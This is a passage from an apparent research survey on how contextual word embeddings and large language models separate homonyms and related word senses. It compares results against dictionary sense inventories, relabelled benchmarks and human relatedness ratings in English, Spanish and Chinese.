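The mapping also shows that only 7,865 of SemCor's labels, or 3.5%, belong to words with more than one Oxford homonym. Studies that average over SemCor therefore mainly measure how well a model distinguishes related senses, and a model could separate homonyms perfectly without much effect on the average.

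### Homonyms in the vectors of four models

Proietti and colleagues then tested whether a model's vectors separate the Oxford homonyms without training for the task. They used the larger versions of four bidirectional models. BERT and RoBERTa learned to predict hidden words, while ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 learned to detect which tokens another model had replaced.

The test uses vectors from each model's last layer and assigns each occurrence the homonym of its single nearest labelled neighbour. The standard test sets contain too few homonyms, so the team pooled them with SemCor and WordNet's example sentences and split the combined data again. Of 2,265 test occurrences of words with several homonyms, they kept the 609 for which every homonym had at least one labelled example. The table gives the results with cosine distance.

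| Model | Correct (%) | Errors out of 609 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.24 | 29 |
| RoBERTa | 93.92 | 37 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 91.30 | 53 |
| ELECTRA | 89.98 | 61 |
| Commonest sense | 84.40 | 95 |

Straight-line (Euclidean) distance gave nearly the same figures. BERT made fewer than a third as many errors as always choosing the most frequent sense, which is good evidence that occurrences of one homonym lie near each other. The gap between BERT and RoBERTa, though, is only eight of the 609 occurrences. The test also left out homonyms without labelled examples, which tend to be rare. It may understate how well DeBERTa-v3 separates senses, because that model's last layer separates them much worse than its middle layers do.

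Proietti and colleagues give examples of BERT's errors. In farming advice about "soil type, drainage, or degree of slope", BERT assigned "soil" to the homonym that means dirt or grime. In "Erosion listed the old tree", where "listed" means tilted, BERT's vector for the word was closest to an example of the everyday sense. The cosine distance between them was 0.76, compared with 0.26 for a correctly classified sentence about minerals "listed" in a set of regulations.

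### One set of predictions at two levels of detail

Proietti and colleagues also trained a small neural network on BERT's frozen vectors to choose among WordNet's fine senses. It chose the right WordNet sense for 74.06% of the same 609 occurrences. When the researchers replaced each predicted sense with its Oxford homonym, 96.39% of the predictions were right. A second network, trained to choose between homonyms directly, did no better, at 96.06%.

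The first network picked the wrong WordNet sense 158 times. In 136 of these errors it confused senses that the Oxford dictionary puts under one headword, and the other 22 crossed from one homonym to another. Merging labels raises any classifier's score, even one that guesses, and the study does not report how many random errors would have stayed within the right homonym. The 22-point difference therefore does not prove that the vectors themselves follow the Oxford division.

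Distances between senses give more direct evidence. For 151 words, Proietti and colleagues compared the average distance between senses of the same homonym with the average distance between senses of different homonyms. With BERT and cosine distance, senses of the same homonym were closer together for 123 of the words (81%). With DeBERTa-v3, or with Euclidean distance, the number ranged from 115 to 120. By chance, this would happen for about half the words.

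This is a much broader test of Rodd's prediction than "bark" and "shade", because it compares related with unrelated senses within each of 151 words. The prediction fails for 28 to 36 of them, depending on the model and the measure. The published counts do not show by how much it fails for those words, or whether readers would agree with Oxford that their homonyms are unrelated.

### Oxford's senses and WordNet's senses

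The Oxford dictionary, like WordNet, divides words into fine-grained senses. Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, ran the nearest-centroid test on both, using about 785,000 example sentences for 79,004 Oxford senses and SemCor for WordNet. They left out words with one sense and senses with fewer than five examples. They computed centroids from 80% of the sentences and tested on the remaining 20%, at each of the 12 layers of five models. Two of the models are versions of BERT, one that keeps capital letters and one that ignores them. The table gives each model's F1 score, in per cent, at its best layer.

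| Model | Oxford | SemCor |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 90.46 | 71.05 |
| BERT (ignores capitals) | 88.68 | 69.21 |
| BERT (keeps capitals) | 88.10 | 69.70 |
| RoBERTa | 87.66 | 69.70 |
| ELECTRA | 86.57 | 70.20 |

DeBERTa-v3 did best on both lists, at layer 7 for Oxford and at layers 7 and 8 (tied) for SemCor. Its last layer scored only 75.94 on Oxford and 55.15 on SemCor. In a follow-up experiment, Teglia and colleagues kept only the first seven layers and trained them further on SemCor and WordNet's definitions. The shortened model scored 79.5 on the standard benchmark, the same as the full model, after 22 hours of training instead of 38.

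Scores depend far more on the choice of list than on the choice of model. The five models are within four points of each other on Oxford and within two on SemCor, but each scores at least 16 points higher on Oxford than on SemCor.

### Why Oxford is easier

Teglia and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap. The first was that WordNet has more senses to confuse, but the test words averaged slightly fewer senses in SemCor (2.82) than in Oxford (2.93). The second was that SemCor has too few examples of rare senses, which could distort the centroids. With exactly five examples of every sense in both collections, DeBERTa-v3 still scored 88.07 on Oxford and 70.86 on SemCor.

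They accept the explanation that the Oxford examples of different senses are less alike. They measured the average cosine similarity between occurrences of a word in the same sense and in different senses, here for two layers of DeBERTa-v3.

| | Same sense | Different senses |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, layer 1 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| SemCor, layer 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Oxford, layer 7 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| SemCor, layer 7 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

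At layer 7, the gap between the two kinds of pair is 0.51 for Oxford and 0.13 for SemCor. Teglia and colleagues conclude that the quality of the examples causes most of the difference in scores. They add that dictionary examples may be less varied and less realistic than SemCor's sentences, which come from 1960s texts.

The conclusion is plausible, because a lexicographer chooses an example to make one sense obvious, while a journalist or novelist has no reason to. But the measurement can't distinguish clearer sentences from clearer divisions between senses. If WordNet divides words into senses that are closer in meaning, occurrences of different senses will be more alike in any text. Counting senses does not rule this out. One list might divide "bank" into the firm, the river's edge and the tilt of an aircraft, and another into the firm, its building and a store of blood. Both have three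 senses, but the second list is harder to apply because its senses are closer in meaning.

Oxford's advantage may also come partly from differences in word form. A word starts with the same stored vector in every sentence, and one layer of attention usually changes it only a little. That fits SemCor, where occurrences in different senses have a similarity of 0.80 at layer 1. The Oxford figure of 0.26 is surprisingly low for occurrences of one word form, possibly because some Oxford senses go with a particular form of the word, as "goods" does with merchandise. The tokens themselves would then differ, and a classifier could tell the senses apart with little help from context. The paper doesn't examine this, but DeBERTa-v3 already scored 72.77 on Oxford at layer 1, against 49.03 on SemCor. Much of Oxford's advantage is therefore present before most of the model's processing.

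To separate the effect of the text from that of the sense divisions, researchers would need to label the same sentences with both lists. The mapping by Proietti and colleagues does this for homonyms. With the sentences and predictions held fixed, changing the list moved the score by 22 points, about as much as the gap between Oxford and SemCor. Sense divisions alone can therefore have an effect that large, though grouping senses into homonyms is a much larger change than swapping one fine-grained list for another.

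### The labels as the bottleneck

A mismatch can also arise because an annotator chose the wrong sense. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, found that such mistakes now account for much of the apparent error of the strongest models. In their tests, a language model reads a sentence with its surrounding text and picks one of WordNet's candidate senses for the marked word. This measures the model's answers, not the arrangement of its vectors, but researchers judge the vectors using labels from the same sources.

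The team started from a benchmark of 4,917 occurrences that other researchers had corrected in 2022. They ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 on it and flagged the 363 occurrences where at least six of the eight disagreed with the label. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed these independently, without knowing the existing label or any model's answer. If at least two chose the same sense, it became the label, which changed 211 labels. The team removed 56 occurrences, 27 because at least two reviewers found no suitable answer and 29 because all three gave different answers.

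They then scored the same stored predictions against each version of the labels. The table shows the percentage correct. Its last column uses a coarser list of senses that the team's company, Glite, had made for a learner's dictionary. ConSeC is a specialised system from 2021, trained on hand-labelled text.

| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels | 2026 labels, coarse senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
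| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 | 98.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 | 98.6 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 | 93.9 |
| Commonest sense | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 76.6 |

GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, although its answers did not change. The last round of corrections changed the scoring of 190 answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong.

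The procedure favours language models, since a label could change only if GPT-5.5 had disputed it. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge this and offer two checks. Claude Fable 5, released after the flagging, gained 3.3 points from the 2026 corrections, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8. Five model families not involved in the flagging unanimously disputed only 16 of the 4,554 unreviewed labels. Neither check rules out a bias shared by all large language models. The review interface also highlighted the senses that earlier annotators or the models had found plausible, which may have influenced the lexicographers.

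Errors in training labels also lower scores. Philippov and colleagues had a frontier model relabel all of SemCor, then retrained three older systems, including ConSeC, with no other changes. The systems' scores rose by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. Mistaken labels in SemCor probably also blur the centroids computed from it, so the score of about 70 that Teglia and colleagues report is likely too low, though by how much is uncertain. If SemCor's labels are about as unreliable as the original benchmark's, where correction raised the best models' scores by ten points, label errors could explain perhaps half of the gap of almost 20 points between Oxford and SemCor. Repeating the nearest-centroid test on the relabelled corpus would show how much of the gap they explain.

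### Distinctions that experts cannot reproduce

Correcting the labels helps only if there is a correct answer. On the hard occurrences, the three lexicographers reached a kappa of 0.537 with WordNet's senses, well below the 0.79 reached by the linguists who sorted senses into homonyms. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Philippov and colleagues deliberately chose contentious occurrences and Proietti and colleagues did not.

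Coarser senses raised both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy. On the 307 hard occurrences that remained, accuracy rose from about 66% with WordNet's senses to 87.5% with Glite's. It rose to between 78% and 81% with three public lists that the team had not designed. As with the homonyms, part of any such rise is automatic. But on the full benchmark, moving to Glite's senses removed about 70% of GPT-5.5's errors and only 39% of those made by always choosing the most common sense. GPT-5.5's errors are therefore much more concentrated among closely related senses than that baseline's.

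One disputed occurrence is "study" in "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth." The earlier label was the activity of investigating, but all three lexicographers chose the written report. This is regular polysemy, and the sentence alone allows both readings. The lexicographers could decide only because "the report" appears later in the text. A vector for "study" that lay between the two senses would represent the sentence accurately, but a nearest-centroid test would mark it wrong about half the time.

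### Where the geometry matches and who is wrong when it does not

Vectors and dictionaries agree best on homonyms. They agree much less at WordNet's level of detail, as do experts with one another. Ordinary dictionaries are less detailed than WordNet but distinguish more senses than a grouping by homonymy. For 100 words with several senses, Philippov and colleagues found that five professional dictionaries divide WordNet's senses into an average of 3.24 groups per word, compared with 4.44 for WordNet and 2.34 for the grouping by homonymy. That grouping matched the dictionaries' consensus only 52.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for Glite's list. A model that separates homonyms well may therefore still miss many distinctions that an ordinary dictionary makes.

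The Oxford score of about 90 is the best evidence that the vectors also reflect distinctions at this middle level. It is weaker evidence that they do so in running text, since the dictionary's examples may be unusually clear. *Toward an Integrative Approach for Making Sense Distinctions* describes a spectrum from homonyms, which all dictionaries and most programs separate, to senses that even lexicographers scarcely distinguish. This order is based on experience, and the paper leaves open whether the accuracy of programs follows it. The results on BERT's vectors agree with the order at least at its two ends.

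If lexicographers agree on a distinction and a word in a clear sentence is still assigned the wrong sense, the error comes from the model or from the method of reading its vectors. "Erosion listed the old tree" is such a case, though the labelled examples may have included few like it. Navigli (2026), who co-authored both Oxford studies, concludes in the survey *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* that bidirectional models still have trouble with rare senses and very fine ones. Errors on rare senses are more clearly the model's than errors on very fine ones, because a rare sense can still be unmistakable.

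"Soil" is harder to judge. The Oxford dictionary treats its "earth" and "dirt" meanings as separate words because they have different origins, but many speakers probably feel that the meanings are related. In the farming sentence, BERT therefore confused two separate words if we go by etymology, but only two related senses of one word if we go by speakers' intuitions.

The finest sense distinctions in dictionaries are often wrong, and word vectors can help to correct them. Kallini and Fellbaum, one of whom helped create WordNet, collected the nouns that follow "make" in several large corpora and clustered them by their word2vec vectors. The clusters corresponded to plausible senses of the verb. As an independent check, they looked at which nouns writers join with "and", as in "apples and oranges", and found that nouns from the same cluster were joined more often. Their method would considerably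 reduce the number of senses WordNet lists for "make". However, it relies on fixed vectors for the neighbouring nouns, so it does not show that contextual embeddings of "make" itself fall into the same groups.

Language models also do better when they don't have to pick from a list. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi et al., 2025) reports that models such as GPT-4o matched specialised systems at choosing among listed senses, a task on which those systems scored about 83%. When the models explained in their own words what a word meant in its sentence, up to 98% of the explanations were correct. A free explanation is easier to get right because it can stay vague about a distinction that choosing between two definitions would require the model to make. For many of WordNet's finer senses, that vagueness may more accurately describe how people use the word.

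## Comparison with human judgements

Dictionaries group senses under headwords but do not record how closely those senses are related. "Newspaper" can mean a company, a printed object or the text inside it, and readers feel that the object is closer to the text than to the company. People can rate how closely pairs of uses are related, and researchers can then check whether the distances between a model's vectors follow the ratings. Because the ratings come from ordinary speakers, they do not depend on a lexicographer's decisions about word history or headwords.

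The usual measure of fit is Spearman's rank correlation. The researcher ranks all pairs by the human ratings, ranks them again by the model's distances, and correlates the two rankings. A result of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Only the order counts, so a high baseline similarity that raises all pairs equally does not affect the result.

### Arranging senses on a canvas

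Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan, in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, had 105 students arrange word senses on a computer canvas, placing related senses close together and unrelated ones far apart. Students saw each sense's WordNet definition and an example sentence from SemCor. The 32 words had three to seven senses each and included six that follow regular patterns of polysemy and six with one sense that seemed less related to the other two. Each student arranged the senses of 14 words. The team divided the distances on each canvas by the largest one, because some students used more of the space than others, and averaged the results for each word.

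For the comparison, the team ran SemCor's sentences through the smaller BERT, summed the last four layers, and computed a centroid for each sense. They measured the cosine distances between the centroids of each word's senses.

The students' distances and BERT's had a Spearman correlation of 0.565, compared with 0.062 when the team replaced the students' arrangements with random placements. BERT's distances therefore reflect how related people find two senses, but leave much of the ranking unexplained. The correlation was higher for verbs (0.623) than for nouns (0.487). It was lowest for words whose occurrences are spread fairly evenly over many senses (0.345, against 0.570 for the other words).

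Nair and colleagues then compared homonymous with polysemous pairs of senses. As Rodd's theory predicts, the distance between senses was greater for homonymous pairs, both on the students' canvases and between their centroids in BERT, although the distances for the two kinds of pairs overlapped more in BERT. The researchers labelled the pairs themselves and describe the comparison as exploratory.

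Their labels follow intuition more than word history. For "table", they counted the piece of furniture and the setting laid on it as related senses, and a table of data as a homonym of both. But the furniture and data senses both come from the Latin *tabula*, so a dictionary arranged by origin would put them under one headword. Labels based on intuition unsurprisingly agree with the students' arrangements. The labels' agreement with BERT's distances is better evidence, since the labels did not come from BERT.

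The team also trained a classifier for each word on BERT's vectors, leaving out senses with fewer than ten labelled occurrences. The classifiers' average F1 was 0.992 on homonymous pairs and 0.752 on polysemous pairs. Cevoli and colleagues found a similar contrast between "bark" and "shade", but this one covers more words.

The classifiers' mistakes also correlated with the students' ratings of relatedness. Across the 20 of the 32 words with enough data to count how often a classifier mistook one sense for another, the correlation was 0.649, compared with 0.518 for BERT's distances on the same words. The two figures are not quite comparable. The classifiers learned from sense labels which of the 768 numbers matter for each word, whereas the cosine uses all of them. The first figure also uses every cell of each word's table of confusions, while the second uses each pair of senses once. If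 those cells include the ones that match a sense with itself, the correlation rises automatically, because a sense is most related to itself and a good classifier usually assigns it correctly.

### Sentences that use two senses at once

To rate how related two senses are, people have to reflect on language, which they rarely do when they read. Linguists have a less direct test called co-predication, in which one sentence uses a word in two senses. "Lunch was delicious but took forever" is acceptable, although "lunch" means first the food and then the event. "The match burned my fingers but ended without a winner" sounds like a joke. Co-predication usually works with related senses but not with unrelated meanings. One exception is "They took the door off its hinges and walked through it", which is odd although the panel and the opening are closely related.

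Haber and Poesio (2020), in *Word Sense Distance in Human Similarity Judgements and Contextualised Word Embeddings*, began by collecting only similarity ratings. They chose ten expressions whose senses follow regular patterns, including "newspaper", "school", "wine" and "Hemingway" (the author or the books), and wrote two short sentences for each sense. Online workers rated the similarity of the highlighted words in pairs of sentences on a slider from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged 87 for polysemous uses, 4 for homonyms, and 92 for different words with the same meaning.

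Ratings varied between pairs of senses of the same word. For "newspaper", workers rated the pair of object and text between 90 and 100, but rated the pair of object and company significantly lower. Sentence pairs meant to evoke the same sense usually scored above 95, but one pair for "glass" scored 48, so the sentences did not always evoke the intended sense.

BERT's and ELMo's similarities did not follow these patterns consistently. For BERT's word vectors, the correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.90 for "lunch" to −0.74 for "glass", and none of the ten correlations was statistically significant. But six of the ten expressions had only two senses and therefore only four sentence pairs each. With four pairs, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. The study was too small to show whether BERT's similarities follow people's finer judgements.

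*Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (Haber and Poesio, 2021), the larger sequel, covered 28 nouns, with several for most patterns. "Lamb", "chicken", "pheasant" and "seagull", for example, can all name an animal or its meat. Some of the nouns also have an unrelated meaning, such as "magazine", which can mean a store for ammunition. This time workers rated both how similar the senses were and how acceptable they found sentences that join two uses of a word. Some of these sentences use one sense twice, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief and was sued for defamation", and others combine two senses.

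The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, average cosine similarities, and how well each model's similarities correlate with the two kinds of rating. The BERT figures use the sum of the last four layers. The word2vec baseline averages the fixed vectors of all words in the sentence.

| | Same sense | Related senses | Unrelated meanings | Correlation with similarity ratings | Correlation with acceptability |
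|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity rating | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.17 | – | 0.70 |
| Acceptability rating | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.70 | – |
| Larger BERT | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Smaller BERT | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| ELMo | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| word2vec | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

Related senses fall between "same sense" and "unrelated meanings" both in people's similarity ratings and in BERT. They lie 22% of the way from the first to the second in the ratings and 17% of the way in the larger BERT model. The word2vec baseline does not separate related from unrelated senses at all, so the other words in these short sentences cannot by themselves account for BERT's result.

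The larger BERT model correlates with the similarity ratings about as well as the two kinds of human rating correlate with each other. This is partly because of the homonyms, whose ratings are so low that any measure that distinguishes them will correlate well overall. Haber and Poesio report that BERT reproduced the finer patterns among related senses poorly. When they clustered the vectors, the senses of homonyms and of some types of polysemes formed clearly separate clusters, while those of other types consistently did not.

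The acceptability ratings are noisier than the similarity ratings. Agreement between workers (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.34 for acceptability, compared with 0.62 for similarity. Workers also gave an average acceptability rating of 0.41 to sentences that combine unrelated meanings, which in theory should always be unacceptable. The lower correlations with acceptability may therefore be due to noise in the ratings as much as to BERT.

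The team had to exclude GPT-2 because it is autoregressive and every sentence began with "The" and the noun, so each noun had the same vector in every sentence.

### Pairs of sentences that differ in one word

A word's vector also depends on the sentence around it. When Haber and Poesio tested sentences for their first study, they found that a word's position and the sentence's length changed ELMo's vectors enough to hide the effect of sense. One solution is to change only the word in the sentence that indicates the sense.

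*RAW-C*, by Trott and Bergen, contains human judgements of 112 ambiguous words. Each word appears in four sentences, two for each of two meanings, and the sentences usually differ by one word. For "bat", someone saw a fruit bat, a furry bat, a wooden bat or a baseball bat. The four sentences form six pairs, two with the same sense and four with different senses. In all, 77 students rated the 672 pairs for how related the word's meanings were, from 0 ("totally unrelated") to 4 ("same meaning"). Trott and Bergen counted a word as a homonym if its two meanings had separate headwords in both Merriam-Webster and the Oxford English Dictionary, which gave 38 homonyms and 74 polysemes.

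The students gave pairs with the same sense an average rating of 3.46 and pairs with different senses an average of 1.31. For pairs with different senses, the median rating was 0 for homonyms and 2 for polysemes. The students thus clearly distinguished homonyms from polysemes, while the difference was "marginal at best" in the distances of BERT and ELMo.

Trott and Bergen also tested how closely the students' ratings match the dictionaries' divisions. A classifier given only a pair's average rating correctly labelled 87% of pairs as same-sense or different-sense, compared with 67% for always answering "different". It correctly sorted 79% of the different-sense pairs into homonyms and polysemes, compared with 66% for always answering "polyseme". The ratings therefore only partly reproduce the dictionaries' distinction between homonymy and polysemy, as one would expect if lexicographers base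 it on etymology.

Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, repeated the experiment in Spanish with 102 nouns and 812 sentence pairs. For example, the sentences for *aceite* ("oil") say that someone bought olive or cooking oil for one sense, and motor or car oil for the other. A group of 131 native speakers rated the pairs from 1 to 5. Same-sense pairs averaged 4.35 and different-sense pairs averaged 2.11.

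The study's main model was BETO, a Spanish version of BERT. In its best layer, cosine distance and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 in absolute value. For comparison, Rivière and colleagues correlated each participant's ratings with the average of all the others. These correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.88 and averaged 0.77, so BETO ranked with roughly the lowest 5% of participants. The corresponding average for the English ratings in RAW-C was 0.79.

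A model can agree with the averaged ratings more closely than an average participant does, because one person's ratings contain errors that largely cancel out in an average of thirteen people, about the number who rated each pair. If every rating equals the pair's true relatedness plus random error, an average agreement of 0.77 implies that a model that measured relatedness perfectly would correlate at about 0.98 with the averaged ratings. BETO therefore falls further short of a perfect model than the comparison with 0.77 suggests, and a model that reached 0.77 would only be as good as one typical person.

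The design also has limitations. Spanish modifiers follow the noun, so the sentences cannot be used to test autoregressive models. The nouns came from the researchers and from earlier lists, and this may have favoured homonyms, since people think of those first when they look for ambiguous words. The sentences also average under five words and are less natural than the running text in SemCor.

### Asking a model for its rating

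A large language model can also rate the sentence pairs itself. This method doesn't examine the model's vectors, but it tests whether a model trained on text can learn the distinctions people make. Rivière and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the same instructions as the participants. Its ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.79, slightly higher than a typical participant's did. The model could not have memorised the answers, because the sentences were new and the ratings unpublished.

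Much smaller models did badly on a similar task in Chinese. In *Context and POS in Action*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) selected 64 homonyms from a standard dictionary, such as *fensi*, which means "vermicelli" and also, as a borrowing from English, "fans". They wrote eight sentence pairs for each word, 512 in all. Half of the pairs used the word in the same sense and half in different senses. Within each half, some pairs had nearly identical sentences and others had quite different ones. Participants rated the similarity of the two meanings from 1 to 7. Ratings of 5 to 7 counted as correct for same-sense pairs, and ratings of 1 to 3 for different-sense pairs.

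The 55 participants were right 86.9% of the time. The models came from the Llama and Qwen families and had at most 8 billion parameters. The best, Qwen3-8B-Base, was right 68.9% of the time. Only a few models did better than guessing, which would give about 50%, and several gave the same rating to all 512 pairs.

The published 18-point gap slightly overstates the participants' advantage, because Xie and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 70%, a cutoff that would also have excluded every model. The gap also does not hold for today's largest models, judging by GPT-5.5's results on the corrected English benchmark.

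Qwen3-4B-Base had the highest average correlation with individual participants' ratings, at 0.51. This is not comparable with BETO's 0.61, which is a correlation with averaged ratings and is therefore higher because individual errors partly cancel out. The study does not report how well the participants' ratings correlate with one another, so accuracy is the only measure of the gap between people and models.

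Similar sentences helped both people and the 8-billion-parameter model when the sense was the same and hindered them when it differed. For example, participants took longer to decide that *fensi* has two meanings when the sentences around it were nearly identical. The pairs in RAW-C and in the Spanish study are all of this difficult kind, which may be one reason the distances between vectors fit the human ratings only moderately.

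Xie and colleagues used the models' vectors only to predict how long participants took to answer. They first predicted reaction times from properties of the words and sentences and from how surprising or uncertain the correct answer was for the model. Adding the angle between the word's two vectors improved the prediction from layer 19 onwards in both Qwen3 models they examined. The improvement was statistically reliable, but with more than 22,000 responses, even a very small one would be. The result shows that the vectors carry some information about how hard a pair is for people, but it does not show whether the two meanings of a homonym occupy separate regions.

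### Categories or a continuum

The ratings have also revived an old dispute about how people store meanings. The categorical view is that the mind has a separate entry for each sense, like a dictionary, while the continuous view is that it has only uses that lie closer together or farther apart. Trott and Bergen (2023) combine the two, arguing from two behavioural experiments that people have distinct senses within a continuous space. The experiments used distances from language models to represent the continuous part.

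The combined view predicts that when two pairs of uses are equally far apart but only one pair crosses a boundary between senses, people will rate that pair as less related. A model with only the continuous part would predict equal ratings.

The Spanish data appear to show such a step. BETO's cosine distance explained 36% of the variation in the average ratings, while a label that recorded only whether two uses had the same sense explained 61%. Together they explained 66%. Ratings predicted from cosine distance alone were too low for pairs with the same sense and too high for pairs with different senses. Rivière and colleagues found this pattern in all twelve models they tested, and conclude that models are less sensitive than people to the boundaries between senses. Trott and Bergen had found the same pattern in English, where BERT and ELMo underestimated the similarity of same-sense uses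 and overestimated that of homonyms.

That may be true, but any imprecise measure of relatedness would produce the same errors. A measure unrelated to meaning would lead to a prediction close to the overall average for every pair, which would be too low for same-sense pairs and too high for different-sense pairs. A partly accurate measure would lead to smaller errors in the same directions. The sense label would also improve the prediction even if people had no categories, because it provides information about relatedness that the imprecise distance lacks.

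For *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms* (2022), people rated how strongly each use of a word in RAW-C involves the senses and bodily action. The difference between two uses on these ratings helped to predict how related people judged them to be, even after controlling for BERT's distance, the sense label and whether the word was a homonym or a polyseme. People's judgements therefore depend partly on graded information that BERT's distances do not supply.

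Imprecision should matter less for GPT-4 Turbo, because its ratings fit the human averages much better than BETO's distances do. Yet at the same GPT-4 Turbo rating, people still rated same-sense pairs 1.12 points higher than different-sense pairs on the five-point scale, which is a large difference. It could still be partly due to imprecision, since 0.79 is well below the 0.98 that a perfect measure might reach. The labels also record the judgements of the native speakers who wrote the sentences to evoke the same sense or different ones, so they would naturally predict other speakers' judgements.

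Haber and Poesio stress that the similarity of word senses forms a continuum. In their 2021 ratings, related senses fell between identity and homonymy, and their ratings varied more than those of homonyms. After correction for multiple tests, 23% of comparisons between pairs of related senses showed a significant difference, against 15% for unrelated meanings and 7% for uses of the same sense. Their later survey, *Polysemy*, concludes that the similarity of related senses ranges from near identity to something close to homonymy. It favours theories in which a word has one entry whose senses form groups, so that readers move between senses more easily within a group than between groups. For example, "newspaper" would have the object and the text in one group and the company in another.

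The two positions are largely compatible, because ratings can drop at every boundary between senses without dropping by the same amount. In RAW-C, the median rating was 4 when two uses of a word shared a sense, 2 when they had different senses of a polyseme, and 0 when they had different meanings of a homonym. The choice of words also affects how continuous the ratings look. Haber and Poesio chose words with regular patterns of polysemy, whose senses people rated as nearly the same. RAW-C did not limit its polysemes in this way and found lower ratings for them. Rivière and colleagues suggest that people may keep unrelated meanings in clearly distinct regions but do not necessarily do so for related senses.

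Whether models have the categorical part depends on how one measures distance. All of these comparisons use plain cosine, which a few dimensions can dominate. The classifiers of Nair and colleagues matched people's ratings better than cosine did, so the vectors may contain some of the information that seems to be missing. But a classifier trained on sense labels would not settle the question, because the labels would supply the categories that the test is meant to detect. Repeating the Spanish and English tests with standardised vectors would avoid this problem, since standardising requires no sense labels.

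## Comparison across layers, model families and languages

Most of the evidence so far comes from BERT, much of it from the last layer or last four layers. Today's large language models are far bigger, and most are autoregressive. To find out whether they also separate senses, and in which layers, researchers have to run the same sentences through many models and measure every layer.

### Two hundred homonyms in 21 models

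In *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison of this kind. They tested 11 bidirectional models (BERT and its relatives) and 10 autoregressive ones from the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The models have between about 100 million and 8 billion parameters.

The team chose 100 English homonyms from a published British list and 100 Chinese ones from a standard dictionary, each with two unrelated meanings. Half the words in each language have the same part of speech in both meanings, and half do not. "Lean", for example, is a verb in "to lean against a tree" and an adjective in "a lean wolf". GPT-4o wrote ten sentences for each meaning of the English words, and ChatGLM4 did the same for the Chinese words.

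Three linguists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, then checked the sentences for grammar and meaning. In Chinese, they corrected or replaced about one in twenty sentences for words with a single part of speech and one in ten for the rest. Ma and colleagues warn that some sentences may still be unnatural, especially those for rarer homonyms.

### The disambiguation score

Ma and colleagues measured separation with a disambiguation score, or D-score, which they computed for each word at each layer. It uses angles because equal steps in cosine similarity do not correspond to equal angles. A fall from 1 to 0.9 is a turn of 26°, while a fall from 0.1 to 0 is a turn of only 6°. The calculation has four steps:

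1. Convert the cosine similarity of two vectors into an angular similarity, which is 90 minus the angle between them in degrees.
2. Average this over all pairs of sentences in which the word has the same meaning (S), and over all pairs in which it has different meanings (C).
3. For each pair of sentences, draw random words other than the homonym, one from each sentence, 30 times, and average their angular similarity. This gives one baseline for same-meaning pairs (bS) and another for different-meaning pairs (bC).
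4. Compute D = (S − bS) − (C − bC).

Suppose that occurrences of a word are 37° apart when they share a meaning and 60° apart when they do not, so S is 53 and C is 30. Random words are 80° apart in same-meaning sentences and 82° apart in different-meaning ones, so bS is 10 and bC is 8. The score is (53 − 10) − (30 − 8) = 21. Uses with different meanings are 23° further apart than uses with the same meaning, and the baselines remove 2° of that because sentences about the same thing resemble each other anyway.

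The correction for anisotropy is only partial. If the two baselines are equal, they cancel, and the score is the raw gap in degrees, which depends on how close together all of a layer's vectors are. Where random words have an average cosine similarity of 0.99, they are only about 8° apart, and two meanings of one word will hardly be further apart than that. The D-score then cannot reach 20, however cleanly the meanings separate. Differences in score between models may therefore partly reflect differences in anisotropy.

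### Peak scores in English and Chinese

The table gives each model's highest D-score, averaged over the 100 words, with the layer where it occurred.

| Model | Parameters | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 434 million | 25.32 (layer 12 of 24) | 6.79 (layer 15) |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 20.81 (layer 15 of 24) | – |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 18.50 (layer 7 of 12) | – |
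| Multilingual DeBERTa-v3 | 278 million | 18.04 (layer 6 of 12) | 10.56 (layer 11) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 16.87 (layer 6 of 32) | 6.65 (layer 24) |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 15.83 (layer 48 of 48) | 2.53 (layer 29) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 15.11 (layer 8 of 28) | 6.43 (layer 9) |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 13.04 (layer 21 of 24) | 1.03 (layer 15) |
| Chinese BERT | 102 million | – | 9.63 (layer 12 of 12) |

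In English, DeBERTa-v3-large beat Llama-3.1-8B by more than 8 points with about one eighteenth of its parameters. Ma and colleagues conclude that bidirectional models represent homonyms better than much larger autoregressive ones. That is true of the best models in each group, but five of the ten bidirectional models they tested in English, including both sizes of RoBERTa, scored below Llama-3.1-8B.

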